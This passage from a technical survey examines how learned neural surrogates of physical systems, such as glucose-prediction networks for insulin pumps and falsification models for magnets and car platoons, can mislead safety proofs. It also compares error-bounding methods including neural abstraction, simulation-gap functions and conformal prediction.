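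They therefore ran the test again with glucose histories from the clinical records. They fixed the seven glucose readings to a recorded sequence, let the solver choose only the insulin doses, and did this for 10,800 sequences. The worst violations were almost as large as before. In one of the recorded histories, glucose falls slowly and then drops sharply:

| Minutes before the last reading | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | M2's prediction 60 minutes ahead |
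|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

A patient at 43 mg/dL is in danger and needs sugar. M2 predicts that the patient's glucose will be high an hour later, and higher still with more insulin. The final drop of 29 mg/dL is steeper than the first test allowed, so the limits meant to describe a plausible patient excluded a sequence that a sensor had recorded. The drop may be a sensor fault, but a controller has to handle sensor faults too.

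This answers the objection for the glucose readings but only partly for the insulin, since the solver still generated the doses. The doses are small and, according to Kushner and colleagues, consistent with what a pump delivers at low glucose. The test shows that the error occurs on inputs close to those in real use, but not how often a patient would encounter it.

The violations were also much smaller when all readings lay between 180 and 300 mg/dL than when they lay below 180. The networks were therefore less reliable at lower glucose levels, where an extra dose of insulin does the most harm. One likely reason is that patients with high glucose often take a correction dose without eating, so that part of the data shows insulin lowering glucose. Another is that 48 per cent of the training readings were above 180 and only 6 per cent were below 70.

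No doctor would test the recorded example by giving extra insulin to a patient whose glucose is 43 mg/dL. The test is also unnecessary, because the law that insulin lowers glucose already shows that the difference between the two predictions has the wrong sign.

### What a safety proof would have accepted

Kushner and colleagues did not verify a controller together with any of these networks, so the consequences for such a proof are inferred here. Suppose the controller is required to keep glucose at or above 70 mg/dL an hour after each decision. In the recorded example, M2 predicts 207.7 mg/dL after the larger dose, so the software would accept that dose for a patient at 43 mg/dL.

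The reversed sign can also make the software favor the wrong action. Suppose M2 predicts a glucose level of 60 mg/dL if the pump gives no insulin, and adds 25 mg/dL for a dose of 0.1 unit. A controller that withholds insulin then fails the requirement to keep glucose above 70 mg/dL, while one that gives 0.1 unit passes with 85. In the patient, the dose lowers glucose further, so the second controller's pass is false assurance. If withholding insulin would have kept the patient above 70, the first controller's failure is a spurious counterexample.

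A single extra 0.1 unit of insulin would do little harm. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) lists insulin sensitivities between 14 and 73 mg/dL per unit for 13 adults, so 0.1 unit lowers glucose by roughly 1 to 7 mg/dL. The danger comes from repeated doses, because five minutes later the sensor still shows low glucose and a controller that relies on M2 could give insulin again for the same reason.

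In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan had already presented a controller that plans insulin doses by solving a mixed-integer program over networks of this kind. M2 takes its split structure from their work. In their experiments based on clinical data, a second network trained on the same records took the place of the patient, which they acknowledge could make the results look better than they would be in reality. If both networks had learned that insulin raises glucose, the simulated patient would have recovered from low glucose after a dose, and the test would have counted this as a success. There is no sign that this happened, since the controller gave no insulin whenever glucose fell below 90 mg/dL.

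The closest thing to a direct test is *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (2023), in which Prendin, Pavan and colleagues trained two networks on one patient's records. They placed each network in a program that tries several correction doses in the network and recommends the one whose predicted glucose is closest to the target. At 60 minutes the networks had errors of 33.16 and 33.45 mg/dL. An analysis of how each input affected the predictions showed that, in the slightly more accurate network, more insulin raised predicted glucose.

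Prendin and colleagues then replayed five periods after meals in a physiological simulation fitted to the patient. With the faulty network, the program never recommended a correction, and glucose stayed in the target range 60.9 per cent of the time, the same as in the original records. With the other network, predicting 30 minutes ahead, glucose was in range 80.7 per cent of the time. The faulty network predicts that insulin would raise high glucose further, so the program gave too little. Five periods from one patient are little evidence about how often this happens, but they show that two networks with nearly equal errors can lead to different treatment.

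### Passing the test by ignoring insulin

A surrogate that violates the law must be wrong somewhere, but satisfying the law rules out only one kind of error. The model that predicts no change satisfies it because it predicts the same glucose for every dose. If a patient with a glucose of 120 mg/dL receives 15 units of insulin by mistake, this model still predicts 120, so any overdose would pass a safety proof that used it as the surrogate.

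M3 has a milder form of the same weakness. Its predictions respond less to insulin than those of M1 and M2, and Kushner and colleagues did not compare the size of the response with that of real patients. If the response is too small, M3 understates the risk of an overdose, even though the predicted effect of insulin has the right sign everywhere. The law also does not constrain timing. A network could predict the correct total fall in glucose but place it an hour too late, and a controller that relied on it might give a second dose before the first had taken effect.

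In recent tests, several networks predicted that insulin would raise glucose or barely change it. Zhang and colleagues trained several types of network on records from 25 people with automated pumps. For forecasts made at 180 mg/dL or more, they added a correction dose of 2 units to the input and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The typical share was 1 per cent for one common type of recurrent network and 11 per cent for another. The second type had the lowest error of all the models at 30 and 60 minutes when the data included the pump's background delivery.

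They trained their own model to agree with a simple set of physiological equations as well as with the data, and it passed 85 per cent of these tests. But when they raised the total insulin still active in the body by 2 units, its glucose forecast for 60 minutes ahead typically fell by only 0.36 mg/dL. They also reported the size of the response because an unchanged forecast passes the test.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and response in two groups of patients, 13 from Manchester and 12 from a public dataset. For forecasts one and two hours ahead, predicting no change in glucose gave a lower error than all six versions of their neural network. In the Manchester group, the two-hour error was 58.9 mg/dL for no change and 64.2 for the best network. Extra training on multi-step forecasts reduced the network's error to 60.1. Choosing the model with the lowest error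 would therefore have selected one that cannot represent treatment. The result applies only to networks that build a long forecast by feeding their own five-minute predictions back in, and other designs may do better.

### Building the law into the model

The sign restrictions in M3 are one way to enforce the law. Ibrahim and colleagues used a softer one, a penalty during training whenever more insulin raised the next prediction. They then simulated the two hours after extra doses of 2 to 15 units. With the penalty, each additional unit lowered the final predicted glucose by an average of 5.2 mg/dL in the Manchester group and 3.4 mg/dL in the other. In an otherwise identical model without the penalty, each unit raised it by an average of 0.07 and 1.70 mg/dL, respectively. For two patients whose simulations they show in detail, the model without the penalty predicted that glucose would climb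 into the high range after a 15-unit overdose.

A penalty discourages violations but does not exclude them, and the model for one of the 13 Manchester patients still had the wrong sign. The size of the response is also doubtful. The same patients' recorded sensitivities average 32 mg/dL per unit, about six times the 5.2 in the models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because insulin keeps working after two hours, but Ibrahim and colleagues say their test validates neither the size nor the timing of the response.

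Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, impose the law as a strict condition. Their model predicts the change in glucose over the next step as a straight-line trend plus a correction fitted to the data. The correction is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, one for each data point, and each curve has a steepest possible slope. This gives an upper bound on how strongly the correction can push glucose up as the dose increases:

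B = √N · ‖α‖ · σ²·e^(−1/2) / ℓ

Here N is the number of data points, ‖α‖ is the overall size of their weights, and σ² and ℓ are the height and width of the curves. If the trend falls by more than B per unit of insulin, the correction can't reverse the sign of insulin's predicted effect. A second condition of the same kind ensures that carbohydrate raises predicted glucose.

The guarantee covers one step at a time, but the dosing decision for a meal uses an eight-step forecast. More insulin lowers the glucose predicted at the first step, and that lower value becomes an input to the next. If the model predicts a strong rebound from low glucose, a later prediction could end up higher with more insulin, and the single-step guarantee does not rule this out. In tests on ten simulated adults, with carbohydrate counts wrong by up to 30 per cent, the method kept glucose in the target range 90.1 per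 cent of the time, compared with 85.9 per cent for a standard dose calculator. Cai and colleagues also computed recommendations from the records of 95 patients.

*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) also uses the test with two copies. It replaces the equations of a glucose simulator with ten small networks, each modeling one quantity, such as the insulin in the blood. The equations determine whether each output should rise or fall with each input, so there are many laws to test instead of one. Two of the networks satisfied all of their laws, and the others violated some by tiny amounts, at most 0.02 mg/dL for the blood glucose network.

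These ten networks describe an average patient and were trained only on simulator data. To match real people, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues added another network for each of 394 patients, which adjusts the rate of change of glucose using inputs such as heart rate and sleep. They compared the complete models with real data and simulated several insulin doses, but they report the test with two copies only for the ten original networks. The added networks also receive the variables for insulin's effect and could in principle reverse that effect. The patients' real glucose was in the target range 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for the verified networks alone and 75.1 per cent with the added networks. The close match to real patients therefore depends on the added networks, which have no proof.

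## Counterexamples that the real system does not reproduce

A search of a surrogate may return a spurious counterexample, much as the insulin test first returned glucose readings that patients seldom show. An engineer can often check a counterexample by giving the same input to the original system. This check is standard practice in *falsification*, which searches for one input that makes a system violate its requirement and does not try to prove safety. Runs of the original system can be slow or expensive, so falsification uses a surrogate to suggest which run to try next.

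### The replay-and-retrain loop

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated magnet that floats above a coil. A neural-network controller adjusts the current to keep the magnet at a reference position, which the search may change at any time within fixed limits. Whenever the magnet strays from the reference by more than about 3 per cent, it must return within two seconds and then stay close for one second.

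The loop starts with one recorded run, in which the reference jumps at random between its limits. The team uses this run to train a small neural differential equation with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and no built-in equations for the magnet.

A second program then replaces the network with a formula, a step called *symbolic regression*. It builds candidate expressions from arithmetic operations, exponentials, sines and cosines, and improves them by a kind of artificial evolution. The team keeps the formula whose simulated runs stay closest to the recordings. In one example, the most complex formula matched the rates of change best but did worse over a whole run, so the team kept a simpler one.

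The formula lets a solver calculate exactly how each change in the reference signal affects the outcome. The solver searches for the signal with the lowest *robustness*, a number that is positive if a run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Kötz and colleagues then replay this signal on the original system. If the robustness is also negative on that system, they have a real counterexample and stop. If not, they add the new run to the recordings, retrain the network from scratch and search again, up to ten runs. In one successful search, the predicted robustness was −2.13 and the replay gave −2.01.

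Many systems also switch between modes of behaviour. *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification* (Kötz and Åkesson, 2026) uses a simulated line of five cars. The search controls the throttle and brake of the lead car, and each of the other four switches between keeping its distance, catching up and braking, depending on the gap in front of it. The surrogate has to capture both the motion in each mode and the conditions for switching. Kötz and Åkesson cut the recordings at the switches and train one network per mode, plus another that assigns each piece to a mode. They then fit the boundary at which each switch occurs. Their solver works on these networks directly, without formulas.

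| Requirement | Searches that found a failure | Average runs of the original system |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet: returns to within about 3% | 10 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Magnet: returns to within about 4% | 10 of 10 | 2.4 |
| Magnet: follows a set course for three seconds | 6 of 10 | 4.8 |
| Cars: last gap never exceeds 40 | 5 of 5 | 5.6 |
| Cars: last gap reaches 15 at least once every 30 s | 5 of 5 | 6.6 |
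| Cars: two rules combining the first and last gaps | 5 of 5 each | 3.4 and 10.6 |
| Cars: last gap stays at 8 or more for 5 s, at least once every 30 s | 0 of 5 | – |
| Cars: every gap stays above 7.5 | 1 of 5 | 19.0 |

Each car search had a limit of 20 runs. The searches needed few runs on the requirements where they succeeded every time. Random sampling took an average of 38.6 runs or more on the first magnet requirement, and between 12 and 37 on the four car requirements for which the new method always found a violation.

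Neither paper reports what share of the replayed failures was spurious, and the number of runs is a poor substitute for that figure. Kötz and colleagues attribute most of the extra rounds to the solver, which often stopped before it had found a solution. Sometimes its unfinished input still made the original system fail. Kötz and colleagues did not count these cases as successes, to keep the comparison of methods fair, but an engineer would still have found a real failure.

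*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) comes closer to counting spurious failures. When a replay shows that a failure is spurious, the method excludes that input and searches the same network again without retraining it. The paper reports the largest number of exclusions before a genuine failure. With a gradient-based search, the method found genuine failures for 14 of 37 requirements. The maximum was zero for seven of these and between one and five for the other seven. With a verification tool instead, the highest figure was nine. These figures are maxima and cover only successful searches, so they do not give the share of failures that were spurious either. Excluding one input also leaves the network's error in place, so a slightly different input can produce the same spurious failure.

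Spurious failures can come from the solver as well as from an inaccurate network. The solver of Kötz and colleagues advances in steps of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds and uses a smoothed version of the requirement. Either approximation can create a violation that the network itself would not show. The team fixed the step length in advance because a solver that could vary it could have produced a failure by taking long, inaccurate steps.

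### Abstraction refinement with a known program

The loop resembles an older one from *model checking*, in which software explores all the states of a finite model. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate it in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* with a program for a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the software merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The original program moves from green to yellow, so the smaller model must allow a step from "go" to "go". The light in this model can then stay on "go" forever, which violates the requirement that red always returns. The software checks this counterexample against the original program, finds that the program cannot produce it, and splits "go" into two states again.

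Merging states can add behaviours but never removes any, so the smaller model is an over-approximation. If it meets the requirement, so does the program. A "safe" verdict is therefore final even for a very coarse model, and only an "unsafe" verdict needs checking. Clarke and colleagues used the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two existing tools could not verify. After three refinements, it found a subtle error. The verdicts apply to the design and do not rule out manufacturing faults in the chip.

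The method is weaker for systems with continuous variables, such as speed or temperature. *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, by Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, shows that software that works with enlarged reachable sets may fail to recognise a spurious counterexample, and that the loop may never end. But if the loop ends with "safe", the verdict is still correct.

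All this requires the program, because the software derives the smaller model from it. The magnet surrogate is built from a few recorded runs, which don't guarantee that it allows everything the magnet can do. A certified error bound could provide that guarantee, but these surrogates don't have one.

| Verdict in the model | Abstraction derived from the program | Learned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
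| Safe | Final | Not final, and no finite number of runs can make it so |
| Unsafe | Software checks the counterexample against the program | A replay on the original system can confirm it |

### One failure refutes, but many safe runs do not prove

A single failing run of the original system shows that the system violates a safety requirement, no matter how inaccurate the surrogate that suggested the run. If the system is safe on that run, all its other runs remain unchecked.

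The car experiments show that a series of safe runs can be misleading. Kötz and Åkesson's searches found no violation of one requirement in up to 100 runs of the original system. FReaK, a competing tool that fits a linear surrogate, found a violation of the same requirement in all ten attempts, after about 1,350 runs on average. Random testing can also miss failures. In one benchmark that Kundu and colleagues used, only 0.15 per cent of 2,000 random runs violated the requirement. At that rate, 1,000 random tests would have a 22 per cent chance of finding no violation.

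Kötz and Åkesson call their method sound but not complete, meaning that every failure it reports is real but it can miss some. For reachable sets, "sound" means nearly the opposite, that an engineer can rely on the "safe" verdicts. A search that finds no failure does not prove even the surrogate safe, because the solver improves an input step by step and can get stuck before it reaches a failure that the surrogate contains.

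### When a replay settles nothing

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, replayed simulated failures with a real self-driving car. They used a hand-built simulator, not a learned surrogate, but replaying failures raises the same problems in both cases. In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. In 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated versions, the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, measured from centre to centre. The team ran two of these failures and five safe versions on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

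They ran each of the two failures four times. In the first, the smallest distances were 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m, so two runs were unsafe, one of them a collision, and two were safe. In the second, three of the four runs were unsafe. One unsafe replay is enough to confirm a failure, so both failures were genuine. But a team that had replayed the first only once would have had an even chance of dismissing it as spurious. If a genuine failure appears in half of all replays, a team needs five safe replays to reduce the risk of wrongly dismissing it to 3 per cent. A single safe replay is conclusive only if the system always reacts the same way to the same test.

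The collision happened because the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attributed the other unsafe run of the same test to a planning error. A replay in which the car fails therefore shows that the car is unsafe, but not that the simulator predicted the failure for the right reason.

Part of the variation came from the starting conditions. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position, and somebody had to start the dummy moving by hand when a timer ran out. The team also tried to repeat track runs in the simulator, but the driving software would not start from the real car's position. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half day for about 25 runs.

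Other counterexamples are too dangerous to replay on the real system. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, studied a water treatment plant whose raw water tank can run too low, and for safety reasons they experimented on a simulator of the plant. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, suggest searching existing recordings for scenes that match a simulated failure, then checking whether the failure persists with the real sensor data. This puts nobody at risk, but a recorded scene does not react to the controller, so the method is better suited to perception errors than to closed-loop failures. A rare scene may also have no match in the recordings.

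In the magnet and car experiments, and in those of Kundu and colleagues, the "original system" is a simulator. A replay therefore shows whether the failure occurs in that simulator, but not whether it would occur in a physical machine. Results from the two can differ greatly. The car simulator differs in some details from the model it is based on, and when Kötz and Åkesson tried a corrected version, every requirement failed almost immediately, including the one that had survived up to 100 runs.

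### What spurious failures cost

If nobody can replay a failure, the engineer has to decide whether to believe it. In the braking example, the surrogate that decelerates at 4.5 m/s² hits the wall when the controller brakes at 42 m. An engineer who trusts this result will make the car brake earlier or drive more slowly to prevent a collision that could not happen. Earlier braking may also do harm by surprising the driver behind.

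A genuine counterexample does not always call for a redesign either. The solver found a violation of the magnet's requirement in which the reference changed too quickly for the magnet to settle. Replays confirmed it, but an engineer might reasonably respond by limiting how fast the reference may change.

Replaying spurious failures takes time. On the test track, each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so nine spurious failures in a row would take about two hours. Distrust may be a worse problem. If most of a tool's reports turn out to be wrong, engineers have good reason to stop replaying them, and may then leave the next genuine failure unchecked. None of these papers measured how often this happens.

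### Optimistic errors that the loop does not visit

Each replay tests the real system on the input that the surrogate predicts will be worst. If the real system does better than predicted, the replay exposes the error and retraining can correct it. But if the surrogate wrongly predicts that another input is safe, the loop does not select that input for replay, so the error can go undetected.

Suppose the controller brakes 42 m from the wall and the surrogate distinguishes dry roads from wet ones. It predicts a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² on a dry road, where the car achieves 5. It has no recordings from wet roads and happens to predict 6 there, where the car achieves 3. The search first finds a collision on the dry road. The replay shows that the car stops in time, and retraining corrects the dry value to 5. The surrogate now predicts stopping distances of 40 m on a dry road and 33.3 m on a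 wet one, so it predicts no collision on either. The real car would still hit the wall at about 12 m/s on a wet road. If the search continues, it will try the dry road again, because the predicted margin is smaller there.

Retraining may correct an optimistic error by luck, since new data can change the network's predictions elsewhere. Kötz and Åkesson also try to steer the search towards unfamiliar inputs. They sample random inputs, divide the predicted robustness of each by its distance from the inputs already tried, and start the search from the input with the lowest result. This favours distant inputs as long as every sample has positive predicted robustness. But once some are negative, dividing by a large distance brings the result closer to zero, so the formula favours predicted failures close to the inputs already tried.

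A surrogate can also lack whole modes. The car surrogate had room for three modes but learned no braking mode, because the simulated cars never enter it. The omission is correct in this benchmark. But if a real car could brake this way and had not done so in the recordings, the surrogate would still lack the mode, and no search of the surrogate would reveal the omission.

The stopping rule can add to the problem. Wang and colleagues learn a model from a plant's logs and compute the probability that the tank runs too low. If the probability is above a set limit, they sample more runs to test whether the counterexample is spurious, with an error probability of about 5 per cent. If the counterexample is spurious, they refine the model and repeat. They stop as soon as the model passes, and report that the plant meets the limit provided the model is correct. In one configuration, the model passed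 after 20 rounds with a probability of 22.7 per cent, while long simulations gave 33.3 per cent. The limit was 40 per cent, so the verdict was right, but the same model would also have passed a limit of 30 per cent, which the simulated plant exceeds. In two other configurations, the final model slightly overestimated the probability, so the loop does not always end with a model that underestimates it.

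To find optimistic errors, engineers have to replay runs that the model predicts to be safe, not only the predicted failures. Fremont and colleagues replayed their five safe versions, and the car kept its distance in 14 of 15 runs. In the remaining run it came within 1.94 m of the dummy, a very near miss, although the simulated car had stayed 5.85 m away.

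## Error bounds that link the surrogate to a reference model

The magnet and car surrogates had no error bound. Adding one makes a surrogate an over-approximation, as in the braking example, and a "safe" verdict then also applies to whatever the surrogate's error is measured against. In that example it was the real car, but only because the example gave the car's true deceleration. Researchers have to get their bounds another way.

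| Method | The bound refers to | It holds for | It takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural abstraction | Known equations | Every state in a chosen region | That the equations describe the plant |
| Simulation-gap function | A detailed simulator | Every state and action in a chosen region | How fast the gap can change between samples, and that the simulator matches the plant |
| Conformal prediction | Recorded runs of a simulator or a machine | A stated share of new cases | That new cases come from the same mix as the recorded ones |

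None of these methods bounds the surrogate's error in every state of a physical plant. The certified bounds limit its error relative to a set of equations or a simulator. The statistical bounds can use data from a physical machine, but they cover only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and only a fraction of those.

### A solver checks the network against equations

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022) train a ReLU network to replace a plant model written as differential equations, because some equations are hard to analyse and a small ReLU network is easier. The network divides the state space into regions according to which units are active, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. Existing software can compute reachable sets for models of this form.

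A learner and a certifier take turns. The learner trains the network on a finite sample of states, using the equations to calculate the correct rate of change for each. The certifier is a solver for nonlinear constraints. It searches the whole region for a state x where

‖r(x) − g(x)‖ > ε

Let r(x) be the rate of change given by the equations at state x, g(x) the network's prediction of it, and ε the largest error the engineer will accept. The solver searches the region for a state where g(x) differs from r(x) by more than ε. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and some neighbouring states to the sample and trains the network again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, ε is an error bound for the whole region. Every trajectory of the equations in that region is then also a possible trajectory of the network with a disturbance of size up to ε added, so the network with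 this disturbance is an over-approximation of the equations.

Unlike the falsification loop, this certifier searches for any large error, so it also finds the optimistic ones. It can do this because it works from the equations and the network's formula, without running anything.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on six models with one to three variables and proved all six safe, in 19 to 308 seconds each. Flow*, an established tool that works directly on the equations, proved only two of them safe, but it was faster on both. It took 1.3 seconds compared with 215 for a jet engine model, and 62 seconds compared with 219 for a steam governor. On a third model its reachable sets grew out of control, and it returned no result for the other three.

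The definition allows for a mismatch between the equations and the plant. The engineer can add a disturbance of size up to δ to the equations, and the network must then match the equations to within ε − δ. If the real jet engine always stays within δ of its equations, the safety proof covers the real engine too. But δ is an input to the method, and the solver cannot check it.

The certification step takes the most time and limits the method to small models. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues made this step much faster by dividing the region into boxes and replacing the equations in each box with a linear function and a proved bound on the remainder. They split any box where the remainder is too large to decide the question. For a spacecraft model with seven variables and a network with three layers of 64 units, the check took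 95 seconds, while the older solver had not finished after an hour.

They also checked a network that predicts the next 50 states of a simple system at once. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, which is below the tolerance of 0.1. The check still found 29 counterexamples and certified 99.03 per cent of the region.

The reference model can be another learned network rather than a set of equations. In their largest experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues compared a network of 66,947 parameters with one of 4.2 million that had learned its dynamics from recorded trajectories. The check ran for 89 hours. A bound of this kind can be correct even if nobody has compared the reference model with a physical system.

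### Sampling the gap to a simulator

An engineer can run a detailed simulator but usually has no formula for it that a solver could search. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) therefore use samples to train a network γ that bounds the gap between the simulator and the simple textbook model they use to design the controller. The bound depends on the state and the action, so it can be tighter where the model and the simulator agree more closely.

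They cover the region with sample points, run both models for one step from each point and record the difference. The network has to be at least as large as the recorded difference at every sample. For the states and actions in between, they add an allowance A:

gap(x, u) ≤ γ(x, u) + A, with A = L₁·√(s² + t²) + L₂·s + L₃·t

Every state lies within a distance s of a sampled state, and every action within t of a sampled action. L₂ and L₃ are the fastest rates at which the gap can change with the state and with the action, so the gap can rise by at most L₂·s + L₃·t from the nearest sample to (x, u). Over the same distance, γ can fall by at most L₁·√(s² + t²), where L₁ is the network's steepest slope. The allowance covers both the rise in the gap and the fall in γ.

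One test used a robot whose wheels let it drive in any direction, simulated in the program Gazebo. The textbook model has two equations, one per coordinate, that add speed times 0.3 seconds to the position. A controller designed for these equations alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle. When Sangeerth and Jagtap included the gap between the equations and the simulator in the design, the robot reached its target. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half. In a second test, a simulated pendulum left its permitted range under a controller designed without the gap and stayed inside under one designed with it.

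The allowance A can be large. With the constants reported for the robot, it is about 0.20, and the fitted bound is at most 0.11 in the first coordinate. Their sum can reach about 0.31, which is more than the robot can move in one step (0.3). Most of the allowance (0.17) comes from the slope of the network γ, not the robot. A smoother network or denser samples would reduce it.

Simulators often include random noise, and then one run per sample is not enough. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller based on one of their earlier gap functions, which treats the simulator as noise-free. In 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting point, a small wheeled robot using this controller collided 44 times. The researchers then repeated every one-step simulation 1,000 times, bounded the gap between the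 surrogate and the average result, and designed a new controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

That count is better evidence than the accompanying theorem, which gives a probability of 95.95 per cent that the *average* trajectory meets the requirement. If a robot clips a wall in a few runs and clears it by a wide margin in the others, its average path may well be safe. Counting individual runs avoids this problem, but the runs all start from a single point. If the collision rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in 1,000 runs. Both papers leave measurements on real machines to future work.

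### Why samples alone give no worst case

Suppose an engineer compares a surrogate with a real car at 1, 2, 3 m/s and so on, and the error in the predicted deceleration is at most 0.1 m/s² at each of these speeds. The error at 12.5 m/s could still be 3 m/s², because the measurements at 12 and 13 m/s don't rule out a spike between them. If the engineer halved the spacing, a spike could still fit between measurements, though it would have to be narrower.

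To rule out the spike, she has to assume that the error changes by at most M for each 1 m/s of speed. M is called a *Lipschitz constant*. No speed is more than 0.5 m/s from a sample, so the error is then at most 0.1 + 0.5·M. With M = 0.2 the bound is 0.2 m/s², and with M = 6 it is 3.1 m/s². The measurements are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the M she assumes. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lipschitz constant as the central assumption behind guarantees without violations in this line of work.

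When the reference model is a set of equations, a solver can calculate a constant that limits how steeply they change, or bound the surrogate's error without one, as in neural abstractions. For a physical plant, nobody can look up this constant, and it may not exist, because deceleration can change almost instantly when a tyre begins to slide or the road turns from asphalt to ice.

Measurements give a lower bound on M, because the error must somewhere be at least as steep as the steepest slope between two samples. They don't give an upper bound, so researchers extrapolate. One common way, described in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021), is to fit an extreme value distribution to the sampled slopes and use its upper end as the estimate of M. This is reasonable if the steepest places resemble the sampled ones. A narrow spike that falls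 between samples affects neither the sampled errors nor the slopes computed from them.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) is more optimistic and concludes that enough data brings the estimate close to the true constant with high probability. Its rule for the number of samples is (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 300 samples, enough for 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of new data points drawn the same way exceed the estimate. A worst-case proof also needs a bound on how far those points exceed the estimate, which the rule does not provide.

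Some papers nevertheless call their guarantees deterministic. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that a constant is known, on the grounds that many methods exist for estimating it from data. The guarantee follows from that assumption, but if the engineer has estimated the constant, the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) needs four constants. It can derive three analytically but has to estimate the fourth, which belongs to the unknown system, and it acknowledges that this estimate is certain to converge only with unlimited data.

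### Conformal prediction takes a quantile of past errors

*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about smoothness, and in return it gives up the worst case. The engineer runs the surrogate and the real system side by side on a number of *calibration* runs that she did not use for training. She writes down one error per run and sorts them. For n runs and a coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the error at position

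k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and 95 per cent coverage, k = 100 · 0.95 = 95, so she takes the 95th smallest error.

Adding the next run's unknown error to the other 99 shows why this works. If the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It is within the bound if it takes one of the first 95, which has a probability of 95 per cent. This result does not depend on the plant, the network or the shape of the error distribution.

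The rule also determines the minimum number of runs needed for a given coverage. For 95 per cent coverage with 19 runs, k is 19, so the bound is the largest recorded error. With 18 runs, k is still 19, but there is no 19th error, so the method gives no finite bound. Coverage of 99.9 per cent requires at least 999 runs.

The bound doesn't limit how large the error can be in runs that exceed it, as four of the 99 recorded runs did in the example. The 95 per cent coverage is also an average over all conditions. If 95 per cent of drives are on dry roads and 5 per cent on wet ones, a bound that holds on every dry drive and fails on every wet one has exactly the promised coverage. Coverage for each condition separately is a much stronger property, and Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* that it is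 hard to achieve without assumptions about the distribution.

They applied the method to simulators, including one of an F-16 fighter and one of patients with type 1 diabetes. Their surrogate predicts the margin by which a run meets or misses its requirement, given parameters such as the time and size of each meal. If the lowest prediction in a range of parameters is still positive after subtracting the conformal bound, they call the range safe with 95 per cent probability. The user has to supply the distribution of the parameters, and the guarantee applies only to parameters drawn from it.

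In one of the paper's glucose results, for a patient with five meals a day, the method labelled the entire range safe, meaning that at most 5 per cent of cases should exceed the glucose limit. In the paper's own comparison sample, 6.6 per cent did. Sampling error may explain some of the excess, but the paper also lists only 10 simulations per range for this case. The algorithm reserves half of them for calibration, so the formula requires the sixth smallest error when there are only five.

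### How a one-step error grows

The bounds against equations and simulators limit the error in a single step or in a rate of change. A safety proof usually covers many steps, over which the surrogate's state drifts away from the plant's. Let e be the bound for one step and Δₖ the distance between the two states after k steps. Suppose the closed loop of surrogate and controller multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L per step.

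To compare the states after the next step, imagine starting the surrogate from the plant's current state. It would miss the plant's next state by at most e. It would also end up at most L·Δₖ away from where the surrogate really goes. Adding the two gives

Δₖ₊₁ ≤ e + L·Δₖ

Both start from the same state, so Δ₀ = 0. Then Δ₁ ≤ e, Δ₂ ≤ e + L·e and Δ₃ ≤ e + L·e + L²·e. After T steps this is a geometric series:

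Δ_T ≤ e·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

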